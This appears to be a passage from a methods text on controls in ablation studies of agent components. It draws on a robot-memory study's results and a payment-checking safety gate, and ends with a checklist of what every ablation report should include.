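Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran controls like this for a robot's memory in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*. The memory stores several kinds of information, such as a route the robot has been shown or how many times it has repeated a movement. The controls are tasks where the robot stores a kind of information but never retrieves it to choose an action. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, after each removal.

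| Removed | Tasks that retrieve the information | Tasks that only store it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | −68.0 | −0.7 |
| Count of repetitions | −62.0 | 0.0 |
| Tools for keeping track of objects | −49.0 | +1.5 |

If removing the route memory had accidentally corrupted the robot's instructions, for example, performance should have fallen in both columns. It fell sharply in one and barely changed in the other, so such an accident is unlikely.

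A control can also reveal a side effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed rules for retrieving memories with a model that decides at every step what to retrieve. Success fell by 17.2 points on tasks that had useful memories to retrieve and by 3.0 on the control tasks, which had none. They explain that the model can retrieve irrelevant memories, which then override what the robot currently sees.

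For a safety component, the control could be a set of tasks without the hazard. For example, a gate that checks payments shouldn't affect an agent that only sorts files. If removing the gate makes file sorting faster or more successful, the gate may be delaying every action or blocking harmless ones. The control result also needs a confidence interval, because a change near zero in a few episodes could hide a real side effect. With 50 paired episodes, if the outcome differs in a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points.

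### What every ablation should report

Most of these mistakes are easy to spot if the developer publishes enough detail. At a minimum, the report should contain:

- The result of every training run, including its violation rate and number of episodes.
- An interval for each difference between two stacks. Separate intervals for the two scores aren't enough when the runs are paired. The report should also state what the interval covers, such as new training runs or only new episodes.
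- Every run that crashed or ran out of time, and how the developer counted it. If eight of ten runs average 90% success and two crash, the average is 90% without the crashes and 72% if they count as zero. Time limits can also favour one variant. In Li and colleagues' ablation, the limit for one reduced version was 7.3 times its typical evaluation time, while two others had less than twice theirs and lost many evaluations.
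- The tuning effort for each variant, including settings tried and discarded. Sheng and colleagues tuned three choices for their corrector and none for the simple script. They point out that this favoured the corrector, which makes its failure to beat the script more convincing.
- Which comparisons, outcomes and margins the developer chose before seeing the results, and any departures from the plan. Sheng and colleagues wrote down their rules and sample sizes before the test. In one condition they failed to save the results of individual episodes, so they interpret only the direction of that effect.
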